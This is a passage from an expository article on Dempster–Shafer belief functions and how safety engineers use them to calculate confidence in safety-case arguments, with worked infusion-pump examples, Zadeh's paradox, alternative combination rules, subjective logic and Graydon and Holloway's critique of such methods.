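# Dempster–Shafer belief functions and confidence in AI safety cases

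## Belief functions and the combination of evidence

Dempster–Shafer theory, also known as the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical method for stating how strongly evidence supports a claim and for combining evidence from several sources. Unlike ordinary probabilities, the degrees of belief in a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1, and the remainder represents what the evidence leaves open. The American statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up in the early 1980s, and safety engineers have used it since the 2000s to calculate how much confidence to place in a safety case.

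A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had found that laws prescribing particular precautions encouraged unthinking compliance and were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect. Operators therefore had to assess their own risks and argue that their controls were adequate. The practice has since spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, defence, cars and some medical devices. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, narrower claims and argument steps below it, and test reports or other evidence at the ends of the branches.

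Each claim in such a tree is true or false. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, delivers overdoses at no more than a stated low rate. Two manufacturers could make this claim in the same words, one after ten years of service records and the other after a week on the test bench, and the claim would deserve different levels of confidence in the two cases. Common definitions of a safety case require a "compelling" argument, and as Graydon and Holloway point out, an authority applying such a definition has to assess how much confidence the argument justifies.

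### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose a bench test supports the claim that overdoses from the pump are rare, and tests of this kind are reliable with probability 0.8. If the test was reliable, the claim is true. If it was unreliable, its result has no bearing on the claim. We therefore assign 0.8 to the claim. We assign the other 0.2, undivided, to "rare or not rare" rather than to the negation, because an unreliable test is no evidence of danger.

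The set of mutually exclusive answers to a question, one of which is true, is the *frame*, written Θ. Here Θ = {rare, not rare}. A *mass function* m gives every subset of the frame a number from 0 to 1, with nothing on the empty set and a total of 1. Mass on a set of several answers supports the set as a whole without favouring any member. For a claim A, which is itself a subset of the frame, belief and plausibility are

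$$Bel(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B), \qquad Pl(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B)=1-Bel(\text{not }A).$$

The belief in A is the total mass that implies A, and its plausibility is the total mass compatible with A. The bench test gives m({rare}) = 0.8 and m(Θ) = 0.2, so the claim has belief 0.8 and plausibility 1, while its negation has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. If all the mass is on single answers, belief and plausibility are equal and form an ordinary probability distribution.

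This is a small instance of the general construction in Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967). Dempster began with probabilities for the answers to one question (was the test reliable?) and mapped each answer to a set of possible answers to another (are overdoses rare?). Because the mapping leads to sets, the probabilities for the first question determine only lower and upper probabilities for the second. The paper also includes a rule for combining sources.

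Dempster wanted to draw statistical conclusions without assuming a prior distribution, while Shafer wanted to use the calculus for evidence that comes with no statistical model, such as testimony. Shafer recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) that he renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief", set out axioms for them, and then wrote *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which gave the theory its vocabulary and elementary examples. He later tried the method on his own house in Kansas, combining evidence from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbours to judge which of two rooms was older.

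Many readers of the book liked its treatment of ignorance. Before any test of the pump, all the mass lies on Θ, and "rare" and "not rare" both have belief 0 and plausibility 1. A Bayesian who spreads probability evenly starts with one half on each, just as if long records showed that half of all such pumps passed. The even spread also depends on how one lists the answers. If "not rare" is split into "occasional" and "frequent", the probability of "rare" drops to a third although nobody has learned anything. In an engineering example from *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002), an expert assigns 0.3 to component A as the cause of a failure and knows nothing about components B and C. An even split puts 0.35 on each of those two, a precise figure that no knowledge supports, while a mass function can leave 0.7 on "B or C". A Bayesian may fairly answer that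 nobody is obliged to use an even prior, but must still choose a single prior.

### Dempster's rule, step by step

The pump example now has two pieces of evidence, a bench-test report and the field records of an earlier model. The masses for the claim, against it and uncommitted are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for the bench report and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) for the field records.

Shafer gives such figures a meaning by comparing the evidence to a coded message. Someone sends a true message about the pump in a code drawn at random. The receiver knows the chance of each code but not which one was drawn, so he tries them all. Decoding gives "rare" for codes with a total chance of 0.7, "not rare" for codes with a total chance of 0.1, and nothing definite for the rest. Assigning (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to the bench report means judging it to be about as strong as that message. Denœux (2020) still uses this comparison to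 present the theory.

Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and places each product on the answers that the two sets have in common:

| | Field: rare (0.5) | Field: not rare (0.2) | Field: uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bench: rare (0.7)** | 0.35 rare | 0.14 conflict | 0.21 rare |
| **Bench: not rare (0.1)** | 0.05 conflict | 0.02 not rare | 0.03 not rare |
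| **Bench: uncommitted (0.2)** | 0.10 rare | 0.04 not rare | 0.06 uncommitted |

The products for the claim come to 0.66, those against it to 0.09, and 0.06 stays uncommitted. The conflict, 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19, lies on pairs that cannot both be true. The rule drops it and divides everything else by 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, which gives (0.815, 0.111, 0.074). In general, for a non-empty set A,

$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C),$$

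where K is the conflict. The combined belief of 0.815 is higher than either source gave alone, as one would expect when two independent sources lean the same way.

The multiplication in Dempster's rule treats the sources as independent, and the rescaling conditions on the fact that they cannot contradict each other if both are right. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, first published in 1993, finds a problem with combining these steps, because anyone who knows beforehand that some pairs are impossible already knows that the sources are not independent. The coded messages avoid this problem because the senders draw their codes independently and the receiver discovers contradictions only after decoding both texts. But Wilson thinks it will often be very hard to say whether real evidence resembles such messages. He instead defends the rule by proving that it is the only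 way to combine the underlying probabilities that satisfies two natural constraints and two "arguably reasonable" assumptions.

### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Their diagnoses overlap only on the tumour, where the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, which the rule removes by rescaling 0.0001 to 1. The combined result makes a tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely, and the final figure does not show that they disagreed.

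Zadeh's own remedy was to forbid the combination. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), written in the 1980s, describes a table with one row per individual and one column per source. Each cell holds the set of answers that the source allows for that individual. Two sources are combinable only if some table with the right proportions has overlapping cells in every row. Meningitis overlaps with nothing that the other doctor allows, so no such table exists. The pump evidence passes the test. Yen (2013) replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with another relational model, built on conditional distributions, in which Zadeh's restriction does not limit the rule.

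Defenders of the rule mostly blame the inputs. The first doctor put no mass on concussion or on any set that contains it, which gave concussion a plausibility of exactly 0, and the second did the same to meningitis. If both exclusions are correct, only the tumour remains. A Bayesian who multiplied the same figures as likelihoods would also end with certainty. Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* treats misunderstandings about the independence and reliability of sources as a common cause of such problems. A user who doubts a source can *discount* it before combining by multiplying its masses by the probability r that it is reliable and adding 1 − r to the mass on the whole frame. With r = 0.99 for each doctor, Dempster's rule gives 0.490 to meningitis, 0.490 to concussion, 0.015 to the tumour and 0.005 to the whole frame.

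That answer is sensible, and the reply seems right about the example. But the rule's sensitivity should still worry anyone who uses it in practice. One percentage point of doubt, which somebody had to think of and quantify, moved the belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.015. Some critics blame the rule itself. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues that the rule has a "dictatorial power" and cannot manage conflict between sources, and recommends a different rule.

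Alternatives appeared early, and they differ mainly in where they put the conflict. Ronald Yager's rule moves it to the whole frame, which treats disagreement as ignorance. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade move each contradictory product to the union of the two sets: if one doctor says meningitis and the other concussion, the product supports "meningitis or concussion". In Philippe Smets's transferable belief model the conflict stays on the empty set, without rescaling, as a sign that the true answer may lie outside the frame. On Zadeh's numbers the rules give:

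| Rule | Where the mass ends up | Belief in tumour | Plausibility of meningitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | tumour 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster, each doctor discounted by 1% | meningitis 0.490, concussion 0.490, tumour 0.015, whole frame 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.495 |
| Yager | tumour 0.0001, whole frame 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
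| Smets | tumour 0.0001, empty set 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Dubois and Prade's rule keeps the most of what the doctors said. Its result is that the patient probably has one of the two main diagnoses, with no way to tell which. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which follows a 2005 reply to Zadeh by Rolf Haenni, reaches the same plausibilities up to rounding, 0.99 for each main diagnosis and 0.019 for the tumour. Smets's model records the doctors' conflict but still leaves meningitis implausible. Wilson thinks the model's open frame is unnecessary, since adding the answer "none of these" always makes the list complete.

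Yager's rule is more cautious than Dempster's, but when it is applied pair by pair, its result can depend on the order in which the evidence is combined. The result of Dempster's rule does not. The choice of rule matters even when the evidence conflicts much less than in Zadeh's example. For the pump, Yager's rule gives (0.66, 0.09, 0.25), and Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same result because the union of "rare" and "not rare" is the whole frame. Belief in the claim is 0.66 under these two rules, compared with 0.815 under Dempster's rule on the same evidence.

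### One report counted twice

In Zadeh's example, a conflict close to 1 signals the problem, but double counting produces no such signal. Suppose a single report gives the claim support of 0.8 and enters the safety case twice, once as a test report and once inside a consultant's summary. Dempster's rule multiplies the uncommitted masses, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and returns a belief of 0.96. A third copy would raise it to 0.992. Shafer notes that the formula, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), goes back to rules for concurrent testimony that Bishop George Hooper published in 1699. It is correct for two witnesses whose reliability is independent, so it doesn't apply to two copies of one report.

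Defenders answer that the rule never applied to such a case, because Shafer's book requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". It is hard to tell when evidence meets this condition. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* reports that Dempster himself stressed how vague the real-world meaning of independence is. Partial overlap is harder to spot than a plain copy. Suppose two analyses rely on the same test rig, which is sound with probability 0.9, and each analysis is reliable with probability 0.889 if the rig is sound. Either analysis alone deserves 0.8. Treating them as independent gives 0.96, but the shared rig limits the result to 0.9 × (1 − 0.111²), or about 0.889. The rule becomes usable again if the evidence is re-sorted into one question about the rig and two about the analyses, which is possible only if someone knows about the shared rig.

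The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld complained that Bayesian theory at least has methods for deciding whether data are independent, whereas Shafer had only intuition. Shafer replied that a Bayesian makes the same kind of judgement in choosing to condition on a piece of information, and that the judgement can't be left to those methods. Both theories therefore depend on this kind of judgement, and Shafer's reply doesn't make it any easier.

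*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions (2015)* takes the objection further and rejects Dempster's rule outright. Its argument is that evidence about one phenomenon is never independent, because all of it depends on how that phenomenon turned out. In its example, two sources agree on how biased a coin is, and the rule makes the coin more biased than either source held. If both give 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails, for instance, the rule returns 0.94 for heads. The example is sound, but Shafer's theory has an answer to it. The rule requires independence between the reasons why each source might mislead, and figures that state the coin's own chances involve no such reasons. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, written in 1992, Shafer excludes combining two belief functions that both rest on fixed chances of this kind.

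### What the number measures

The coin example raises an older dispute about what a belief of 0.8 means. On one reading, the true probability of the claim is unknown but at least 0.8. This reading fits the mathematics, since every belief function gives the minimum probabilities over some set of probability distributions. Peter Walley built a separate theory of imprecise probability on lower bounds, which he interpreted as the highest prices a person would pay for bets. He revised them by Bayesian conditioning rather than Dempster's rule.

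Shafer reads the number as a measure of evidence. In his example, a witness called Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like her have been right 90% of the time, so he has a 0.9 degree of belief that a tree fell. The 90% measures how often such witnesses were right about all sorts of things, not how often trees fall on cars. Shafer regards the set of probability distributions that give the claim at least 0.9 as a mathematical construct with no meaning of its own. Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, objected that belief is the probability that the evidence proves the claim, while people should want the probability that the claim is true. Shafer answered that sometimes no such probability exists, because nobody has the evidence to construct one.

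The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin traced many of the theory's apparent paradoxes to confusion between the two readings of belief functions. It makes sense to update a belief function on new information if it is a generalised probability, and to combine it with other evidence if it represents evidence. Dempster's rule combines evidence, so it belongs with the second reading, and problems arise when people apply it to belief functions meant as probability bounds.

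The pump evidence illustrates the problem. If the figures are read as bounds on probability, the bench report puts the probability that overdoses are rare between 0.7 and 0.9, and the field records put it between 0.5 and 0.8. If both are correct, the probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.815 and a plausibility of 0.889, both above that range. This is not a problem if the figures are read as measures of evidence, because two independent sources that both support a claim should together support it more strongly than either does alone.

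Shafer has become more modest about what such support means. In 2016, he calls belief-function assessments "legitimate arguments, which may or may not be persuasive", and compares the calculus to another tool in a toolbox. In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) looks to the history of probability updating for insight into its limits. If an assessor took the pump's 0.815 as a lower bound on the probability that overdoses are rare, they would be relying on a figure that is ruled out by the field records when those are read the same way.

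## Calculating confidence in a safety argument

Combining the bench report and the field records gave the claim about the pump's overdoses a belief of 0.815. A full safety case contains many such claims, and the assessor has to decide about the one at the top. Methods based on belief functions calculate confidence in the top claim in three stages. Experts first rate the evidence and, in most methods, each argument step. The method then converts these ratings into masses. Finally, a formula propagates the masses up the argument tree, one step at a time, until the top claim has a belief, a disbelief (the belief in its negation) and some uncommitted mass. Nešić et al. (2021) describe one use in which the assessor accepts the claim if its belief reaches a preset threshold.

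Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, would ask reviewers to judge only the basic elements of an argument, then calculate confidence in the whole from their answers. They cite psychological research in which people handled complex inferences from uncertain sources badly. By 2016, Graydon and Holloway had found twelve proposals for such calculations, five based on Bayesian networks, one on weighted averages and six on Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, preferred belief functions because Bayesian networks need expert users and a lot of input before they yield any result.

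### From ratings to masses

Cyra and Górski, who first presented their method in 2008, ask for two ratings of each fact, assumption and inference. The decision scale has four levels: "rejectable", "opposable", "tolerable" and "acceptable". It expresses the balance between supporting and contrary evidence. The confidence scale has six levels, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure", and expresses how much evidence is still missing. If the levels of each scale are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the ratings become two numbers, Dec and Conf, and

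$$Bel = Conf \times Dec, \qquad Pl = 1 - Conf \times (1 - Dec).$$

Confidence is the total committed mass, and the decision divides it between the claim and its negation. In one example, medical devices appear to meet a European directive but have not yet been formally certified. The assessor rates the claim of conformity "acceptable" (1) "with very high confidence" (0.8), which gives a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. If the devices miss one significant requirement and the evidence has larger gaps, the ratings drop to "opposable" (1/3) "with high confidence" (0.6). Belief is then 0.2, disbelief is 0.4, and 0.4 stays uncommitted. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, experts also give a decision rating and a confidence rating for each of the lowest claims in the argument tree.

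Ayoub and colleagues ask reviewers to state directly, as numbers, how far the evidence is sufficient for the claim it supports and how far it is insufficient. The second question is meant to counter confirmation bias. As a warning, they cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case missed the fatal design flaws because the people who wrote and reviewed it took past success as proof that the aircraft was safe. The new questions also change the frame. A mass of 0.8 now supports "this evidence is sufficient", which is not quite the same as "this claim is true", because a true claim can have insufficient evidence.

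Nair and colleagues (2014, 2015) break the rating down further. Experts answer checklist questions about each item of evidence, such as whether the testers ran the right version of the software. Nair and colleagues then combine the answers using evidential reasoning, which applies Dempster–Shafer theory to decisions with many criteria. In their survey of 21 experts, 13 agreed that the approach would improve the accuracy of assessments. This is only weak evidence that it would, because the survey collected opinions and did not measure accuracy.

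### Steps with several premises

Suppose the pump has a second identified hazard, air bubbles in the line, and verification of the bubble detector gives the claim "bubbles are handled" masses of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The next claim up the tree is "all identified hazards are handled". The analyst has to choose how the two premises bear on this claim, and the belief in it depends on that choice.

Cyra and Górski distinguish four types of step. Each step has a *warrant*, the stated reason why the premises support the conclusion, and assessors rate the warrant too. *Complementary* premises each cover part of the conclusion, so belief in the conclusion c is a weighted average of the beliefs in the premises a₁ to aₙ, reduced by any doubt about the warrant w:

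$$Bel(c)=Bel(w)\,\frac{k_1Bel(a_1)+\dots+k_nBel(a_n)}{k_1+\dots+k_n}.$$

The weights k express how much of the conclusion each premise covers, and disbelief follows the same formula. If the premises are all *necessary*, and sufficient together, the average gives way to a product:

$$Bel(c)=Bel(w)\,Bel(a_1)\cdots Bel(a_n), \qquad Pl(c)=1-Bel(w)\,[1-Pl(a_1)\cdots Pl(a_n)].$$

Rejecting one premise now means rejecting the conclusion. In a third type of argument, the premises together are enough to establish the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true if one of them fails. For example, a device that breaches the medical directive may still give correct readings. Belief in the conclusion is again the product, but its plausibility stays at 1. The fourth type combines independent arguments that each support the whole conclusion. Cyra and Górski use Yager's rule for this, which gives the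 pump's overdose claim 0.66, while Ayoub and colleagues use Dempster's rule and get 0.815.

With 0.815 as the starting point, equal weights and no doubt about the warrant, the claim that all identified hazards are handled comes out as follows:

| Type of step | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary premises (average) | 0.807 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| All premises necessary (product) | 0.652 | 0.200 | 0.148 |
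| Premises sufficient together only | 0.652 | 0 | 0.348 |

Ayoub and colleagues use the average for hazards, so their figure is (0.815 + 0.800) / 2 = 0.807. They deliberately leave out the product because they think every premise of a safety case should contribute something, and a reviewer can directly check any single premise that could defeat the whole argument, without aggregation. This reasoning is hard to accept here because the claim that all hazards are handled is false if a single hazard is not, and an average lets strong evidence about overdoses make up for weak evidence about bubbles.

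This method accounts for coverage more carefully. Suppose a system has ten safety requirements. Formal verification, with masses (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), covers the first four, and tests, with masses (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), cover the fourth to the tenth. Three requirements then have a belief of 0.7, six have 0.5, and the one that both sources cover has 0.815. The average belief over all ten is 0.592.

Gaps in coverage lower the figure further. The paper's worked example starts from the same two hazard claims, 0.815 and 0.8, but the reviewer finds that a justification behind the 0.815 holds in only 80% of cases, which lowers the average to 0.726. A third listed hazard has no mitigation, which multiplies the result by two-thirds. The argument also ignores hazards that occur together, which the reviewer weights at 30%, and the hazard list omits three of six hazards. The top claim ends with a sufficiency of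 0.169, an insufficiency of 0.022 and 0.809 uncommitted. Most of the loss comes from what the argument leaves out, and the reviewer can tell the manufacturer which gap to close first. But the calculation treats an unmitigated hazard only as missing information, whereas many engineers would treat it as a reason to think the system unsafe.

### A comparison with human judgement

Cyra and Górski checked their formulas against people's judgements. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology, gave them a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument and split them into three groups. One group worked with independent arguments, one with complementary premises and one with necessary premises. Each student read five short arguments and rated each conclusion for ten random sets of premise ratings, for a total of 50 judgements. The students later repeated ten of these judgements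 to check their consistency. Cyra and Górski dropped participants who had cheated, left gaps or given plainly unreasonable answers, and kept 24 questionnaires.

They had no evidence that the verbal levels really lie at equal distances, so they used the students' answers to fit a separate spacing of the levels for each formula. They then measured how far the formula's results lay from the students' judgements. The figures below are root-mean-square differences, where 1 is the distance between neighbouring levels of a scale:

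| Type of step | Student against own earlier answer: confidence | Student against own earlier answer: decision | Formula against student: confidence | Formula against student: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arguments | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Complementary premises | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| All premises necessary | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The formulas differed from the students' judgements by 0.66 to 1.10 levels, and the students differed from their own earlier judgements by 0.62 to 1.03. Cyra and Górski conclude that the fit is about as good as such data permit. That seems right, but the experiment used the same answers to fit the spacing and to test it, so the errors on fresh arguments would probably be larger. A typical error of about one level on a six-level scale is also not small, and 0.8 of a level on a four-level scale is proportionally larger. And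 since the benchmark was the opinion of students, the experiment can show at most that the formulas imitate human judgement, not that either is correct.

### Doubt about the inference

A test can be perfectly sound and still prove little about the claim above it. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, therefore separate two doubts: whether the premise can be trusted, and whether it is appropriate for the conclusion. They fault Cyra and Górski for not treating confidence in inferences explicitly, which is a little unfair because the belief in the warrant does that work. In the simplest case, with one premise B and one conclusion A, their formula is

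$$g(A)=p \times g(B),$$

where g is their measure of confidence, equal to belief, and p is the confidence in the inference.

Guiochet and colleagues took the formula from a Bayesian network, but it also follows from Dempster's rule. Evidence for the premise puts mass g(B) on "B is true", and evidence for the inference puts mass p on "if B, then A". Each leaves the rest of its mass uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, which gives four products. One of them, p × g(B), lies on "B is true, and if B, then A", which implies A. The other three lie on sets of answers that still allow A to be false, so they add nothing to the belief in A. No pair is contradictory, so no rescaling is needed. If the belief that a bench test is sound is 0.8, and the belief that bench conditions match hospital use well enough is 0.9, the belief in the claim about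 hospital use is 0.72.

For two *alternative* premises B and C, each of which supports the conclusion independently, the formula becomes

$$g(A)=p\,g(B)+q\,g(C)-p\,q\,g(B)\,g(C),$$

with q as the confidence in the inference from C. The model assumes that no premise is ever false, so it has no place for contrary evidence. The pump's bench report and field records would yield 0.85 for the overdose claim, slightly more than Dempster's 0.815, because the masses of 0.1 and 0.2 against the claim disappear.

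*Complementary* premises gave them more trouble. After several simulations they settled on a formula of their own, in which p and q are the weights of the two premises and also determine the confidence in the step, through their average v = (p + q)/2:

$$g(A)=v\,[\,g(B)g(C)+(1-q)\,g(B)(1-g(C))+(1-p)(1-g(B))\,g(C)\,].$$

When both weights are 1, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidences in the two premises, which is 0.652 for the pump's two hazards. When both weights are 0.5, it is half the average of those confidences, or 0.404, and even complete confidence in both premises would yield only 0.5. These parameters therefore don't let an analyst express both that each premise covers half of the conclusion and that the step from premises to conclusion is beyond doubt.

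Once there is a formula, one can work out which input affects the result most. Guiochet and colleagues do this with a tornado graph. They move one input from its minimum to its maximum while holding the others fixed, record how far the top figure moves, and repeat this for every input. In the alternative formula, with 0.7 for the bench report and 0.5 for the field records, moving the bench report's figure from 0 to 1 raises the result from 0.5 to 1, while moving the field records' figure from 0 to 1 raises it only from 0.7 to 1. The bench report is therefore the input to examine first. Ranking weak points this way requires less accurate numbers than applying a pass mark does, because the ranking can still be right despite errors that would make the top figure worthless.

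*Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Wang, Guiochet and colleagues, 2019) rebuilds the approach on Dempster's rule and gives formulas for one, two or any number of premises. Premises can be complementary or redundant, according to *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, a summary by LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory behind this work.

The group also tried the approach on railway signalling. The European standard EN 50129 requires a safety case and recommends development techniques according to how much safety depends on the equipment. It does not explain how those techniques lead to the high-level safety objectives, so that link rests on what experts believe about the techniques. In *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018), Wang, Guiochet and colleagues drew the missing reasoning in GSN, surveyed safety experts to estimate the confidence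 parameters, and showed how to apply the results to a wheel slide protection system, which stops a train's wheels from locking under braking. The survey provides inputs that other papers invent for their examples, but it does not test the resulting confidence, because nobody knows the right value for the standard.

Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, write each step as a set of logical rules and assign masses to the rules. Two premises can support a conclusion through "if B, then A", "if C, then A" and "if B and C, then A". Using only the joint rule gives a product, while using only the separate rules gives the formula for alternative premises. Many real steps fall between these two cases. Suppose both premises are certain and the three rules have beliefs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. The conclusion fails to follow only if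 all three rules fail, so its belief is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.88.

They also add rules for false premises, such as "if not B, then not A". With a single premise, disbelief in the conclusion equals disbelief in the premise times belief in this rule. These rules let the analyst decide at each step whether a false premise refutes the conclusion or only stops supporting it. Cyra and Górski had built that choice into their types of step. The added rules mean more numbers to elicit, and the group reworked its elicitation method in *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* and again in the 2024 paper.

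Experts, however, first express their opinions in words. According to *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation*, numbers are often a naive encoding of such opinions, and the 2024 paper includes a version without numbers. This version uses an ordered scale of levels and takes the lower of two levels instead of multiplying. A chain of ten steps all rated "high" therefore stays "high", whereas ten steps of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35. The qualitative version avoids false precision, but it doesn't account for how many small doubts add up.

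### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, a calculus developed by Audun Jøsang, offers another source of masses: counting. An *opinion* about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u (the uncommitted mass) and a base rate a, the probability one would give the claim without any evidence. From r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W},$$

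where the constant W, usually 2, controls how fast uncertainty shrinks. The pump's bench report, with masses (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), corresponds to seven favourable results and one unfavourable one. Every opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, with parameters α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W. For the bench report and a base rate of one half, this is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2 and a mean of 0.8. Seventy favourable and ten unfavourable results would give a mean of about 0.87 and a much narrower curve.

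The mapping suits a claim only if each counted result is itself a verdict on that claim. If seven of eight bench runs pass without an overdose, the mean of 0.8 estimates the chance that the next run will pass. It does not support the claim that overdoses are rare, because a pump with that record is plainly dangerous. To support that claim, each result would have to be something like a test campaign that met or missed the target overdose rate.

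Subjective logic merges independent opinions about one claim with *cumulative fusion*, which adds the underlying counts. For the pump's bench report and field records, this gives (0.705, 0.159, 0.136). The belief of 0.705 is lower than the 0.815 from Dempster's rule and barely above the 0.7 from the bench report alone. For dependent sources, subjective logic uses *averaging fusion*. If a report with a belief of 0.8 enters the safety case twice, the belief stays at 0.8 under averaging fusion but rises to 0.96 under Dempster's rule. The analyst still has to notice the dependence and choose the right operator.

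Duan and colleagues brought the opinion and its beta distribution into safety cases in 2015. Herd, Kelly and colleagues report in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) that Duan's group concluded real cases might need more complex operators than the basic ones. Yuan and colleagues followed in 2017 with templates for four kinds of step. Herd and colleagues assign an opinion to every goal, assumption and piece of evidence in a GSN tree, and an operator to every link.

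Their scheme separates two situations that earlier methods tended to merge. Two tests of the same safety barrier are evidence about one claim, so the scheme fuses their opinions. Two different barriers, either of which would stop the hazard, are two claims joined by "or". When all premises must hold, the operator multiplies the beliefs and adds a share of the uncertainty that depends on the base rates. With base rates of one half, the pump's two hazard claims give 0.699, compared with a plain product of 0.652.

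After any such combination, the analyst makes an inference and supplies two further opinions on how far the conclusion holds, one for if the premises are true and one for if they are false. An analyst can carry an assumption upwards as an explicit condition ("the system is safe, given A") or, similarly, absorb it at one point by supplying an opinion on the assumption itself. The scheme marks an absorbed assumption so that nobody discounts for it again higher up in the argument.

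In their example, each inference has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if its premises are true, and false premises completely refute the conclusion. The tree has three levels of goals above the evidence. With no information about the evidence, the top claim is completely uncertain. When the evidence has more realistic beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even when every piece of evidence has a belief of 1, belief falls from 0.95 to 0.91 to 0.86 along one branch on the way to the top, because each inference adds uncertainty.

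A taller argument tree loses more confidence. Ten successive inferences, each rated 0.95, limit confidence in the top claim to about 0.60, however good the evidence. That is reasonable if each step is a separate opportunity for error. But safety cases also include intermediate claims that only make the argument easier to read, and unless the analyst rates those steps as certain, adding them lowers the argument's score.

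## Whether the calculated confidence can be trusted

A figure such as 0.807 for the pump's hazards is useful only if it drops when the safety case gets worse. In a 2016 NASA report and a 2017 journal article, Graydon and Holloway checked this for the twelve proposals they had collected. They tried to reproduce each published example, then altered the argument or the evidence and looked for results that no sensible engineer would accept. They kept each method's original weights, ratings and formulas where they could, to avoid being accused of misusing it.

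Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve proposals, including five of the six based on belief functions or a close relative. The sixth, by Guiochet and colleagues, had no worked example to reproduce. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) later mistakenly counted it among the methods that had failed. Graydon and Holloway did notice that the Guiochet proposal's general formula for complementary premises gives some confidence to a conclusion whose premises are all false, while its table for two premises gives none. Their study does not cover the Toulouse group's 2019 version, which came later.

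Some of the failures had little to do with belief functions. A question in the checklist by Nair and colleagues is whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled and checked the list of hazards. If these people are known to be incompetent, the answer is still yes, because their record is information on their competence, and the method can give very high confidence in their work. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% in one of the Bayesian networks, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

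A counterexample doesn't show how often a method goes wrong. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method that gives odd results in extreme cases might still be accurate enough in most, but they want its proposers to show this with experiments or historical data. Three of their examples concern the basic operations of averaging, multiplying and fusing.

### One bad hazard among many

Graydon and Holloway took an example published by Ayoub and colleagues, which has the same masses as the pump, and extended it from two hazards to 21. Doing the same for the pump adds nineteen hazards like the air bubbles, each with masses of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) from formal verification. The average across all 21 hazards, including the overdose claim at 0.815, is 0.801.

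Now suppose that the engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so that the proof shows nothing about it. Graydon and Holloway change its masses to (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), and the average becomes

$$\frac{19\times 0.8+0.05+0.815}{21}=0.765.$$

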